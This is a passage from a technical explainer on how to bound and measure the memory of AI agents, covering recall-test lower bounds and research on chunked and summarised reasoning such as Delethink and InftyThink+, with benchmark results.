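To isolate the agent's own memory, a tester would have to put the agent through two different histories, each followed by the same observations. The classic algorithm L\* learns a machine by asking many questions of this kind. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) points out that this is impractical for an agent that operates a live user interface, because nobody can query it thousands of times. Its method learns from two to ten recorded runs. Repeated queries are more practical with a simulator, and CPLUS already uses them to turn a planning program into a finite machine.

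### What a memory test can prove

A test can prove that an agent has at least a certain number of memory states. Suppose the tester picks one of N items at random, shows it to the agent and asks for it later, when nothing the agent observes reveals the answer. Let $P(m \mid i)$ be the probability that the agent is in memory state $m$ if the item was $i$, and $P(i \mid m)$ the probability that it answers $i$ in that state. Its probability of answering correctly is

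$$p = \frac1N\sum_i\sum_m P(m\mid i)\,P(i\mid m) \;\le\; \frac1N\sum_m\sum_i P(i\mid m) \;\le\; \frac kN.$$

The first inequality holds because $P(m \mid i)$ is at most 1, and the second because the probabilities of the different answers in any one memory state add up to at most 1. The agent therefore has at least $pN$ memory states.

If an agent can recall a random six-digit code 90 per cent of the time, it has at least 900,000 memory states. If it gets the code wrong 90 per cent of the time, it still has at least 100,000. A low score shows that the agent is unreliable, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the number of memory states it has, because the agent might do much better with a different prompt or if someone told it to write the code down.

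In Gross's experiments, language models often failed to count the rows of a matrix, though they clearly had enough memory to do it. Many of the networks needed a matrix with 32 rows, and in 38 of 95 answers the model wrote 30, 31, 33 or 34. Counting to 32 takes only five bits, and the model has to write out all of a taxi network's roughly 1,600 weights.

Tests in repeated games have similar limits. If a player's move depends on what happened ten rounds ago, even with everything since then held fixed, the player must remember something for ten rounds, but that could be a single bit, which takes two memory states. A player that seems to react only to the last round may still be counting rounds so that it can defect at the end.

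### Reasoning with a short carried text

An experimenter can impose an upper limit by deleting everything except a short text. This is what Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) do in *The Markovian Thinker*. In their method, Delethink, a model reasons in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. After the first chunk, the software deletes everything except the question and the last 4,000 tokens, and the model writes 4,000 more. This repeats until it finishes or reaches the limit on chunks. (The software also keeps the first hundred or so tokens of the reasoning, in case they contain a plan.) With chunks of C tokens, a carried text of m tokens and at most I chunks, the model can write up to

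$$C + (I-1)(C-m)$$

tokens. With five chunks, this gives 8,000 + 4 · 4,000 = 24,000.

The model can preserve an older result only by writing it again before it drops out, like an agent that copies a fact forward. In training, the model is rewarded only for a correct final answer, so it has to learn for itself what to carry over.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in this way and compared it with the same model trained to reason in one piece for up to 24,000 tokens. The chunked model did as well or better on competition maths. When both models were allowed more tokens than in training, the chunked model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, while the other levelled off. After further training with a limit of 96,000 tokens, the chunked model solved 49 per cent of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, and wrote 36,000 tokens on average.

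Halving the chunks to 4,000 tokens made little difference. With 2,000-token chunks and 1,000 tokens of carried text, the model did worse, but still better than before training.

A carried text of a few thousand tokens is therefore enough for many hard maths problems, and they may require much less. But even a text of 1,000 tokens allows far more memory states than the controllers in the POMDP benchmarks had. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5{,}000}$ possible texts of that length, each of which counts as a memory state, whereas the controllers had at most 16 states.

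Larger models could work this way without being trained to. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B-A3B kept most or all of their usual performance with chunks of 16,000 tokens, but lost some accuracy with chunks of 8,000. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS solved 161 questions with chunks and 159 without, and Qwen3 solved 138 either way.

Aghajohari and colleagues also looked for a task where the method would fail, and chose crosswords because the solver must remember the words already found. The two large models did about as well as usual on 7 × 7 grids but worse on 14 × 14 grids. The paper suggests that the grid and its entries may not fit in the carried text, but a 14 × 14 grid has at most 196 letters, which should fit in a few hundred tokens. More likely, the models failed to copy the grid into the carried text in time, which training might correct.

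A model can do better after losing most of its own reasoning. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect this is because models reason best in short contexts, since most of their early training uses short texts. They cite two retrieval benchmarks, RULER (2024) and NoLiMa (2025), as evidence that the context models can use effectively is shorter than their nominal limit. Both benchmarks predate the current models, and both measure how reliably a model finds information on average. Even a model that does badly on such tests may have a huge number of memory states, by the argument about the six-digit code.

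Deleting the history worked for maths, but Aghajohari and colleagues say it could never work for retrieval from a long text, where the model may need any part of the text.

### Summaries that suit their reader

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, let the model decide when to stop and what to keep. It reasons for a while and writes a summary, and in the next round it sees only the question and that summary. In the examples that taught it this format, each stretch of reasoning had about 6,000 tokens and each summary at most about 1,000. Reinforcement learning then improved the whole process. The table compares the percentage of correct answers with that of models that had similar training but reasoned in one piece:

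| Model | Test | In one piece | With summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 38.8 | 50.9 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | AIME 2025 | 31.0 | 35.8 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | GPQA-Diamond | 29.8 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | AIME 2024 | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | AIME 2025 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | GPQA-Diamond | 47.0 | 49.0 |

The gains are large for the smaller model and small for the larger one. Part of the gain may come from longer reasoning, since the smaller model wrote an average of 23,400 tokens on AIME 2024 with summaries and 18,300 without. That test has only 30 problems, so 12 percentage points is fewer than four problems.

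Yan and colleagues also replaced the smaller model's summaries with ones written by another language model. This raised the score on AIME 2024 from 29.5 to 32.4 per cent before reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 50.9 to 48.4 per cent afterwards. The model had learned to write summaries that worked better for it than the other model's. The timing of summaries mattered too, since interrupting the trained model at fixed or random points lowered its score on the same test by 2.5 to 3 percentage points.

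In terms of the machine with k memory states, training had adapted the update function and the output function to each other. A verifier that labels memory states by reading the summaries may therefore get them wrong. Two summaries that look equivalent to a person may lead the model to different actions, so the verifier can treat them as the same state only after showing that they lead to the same actions.
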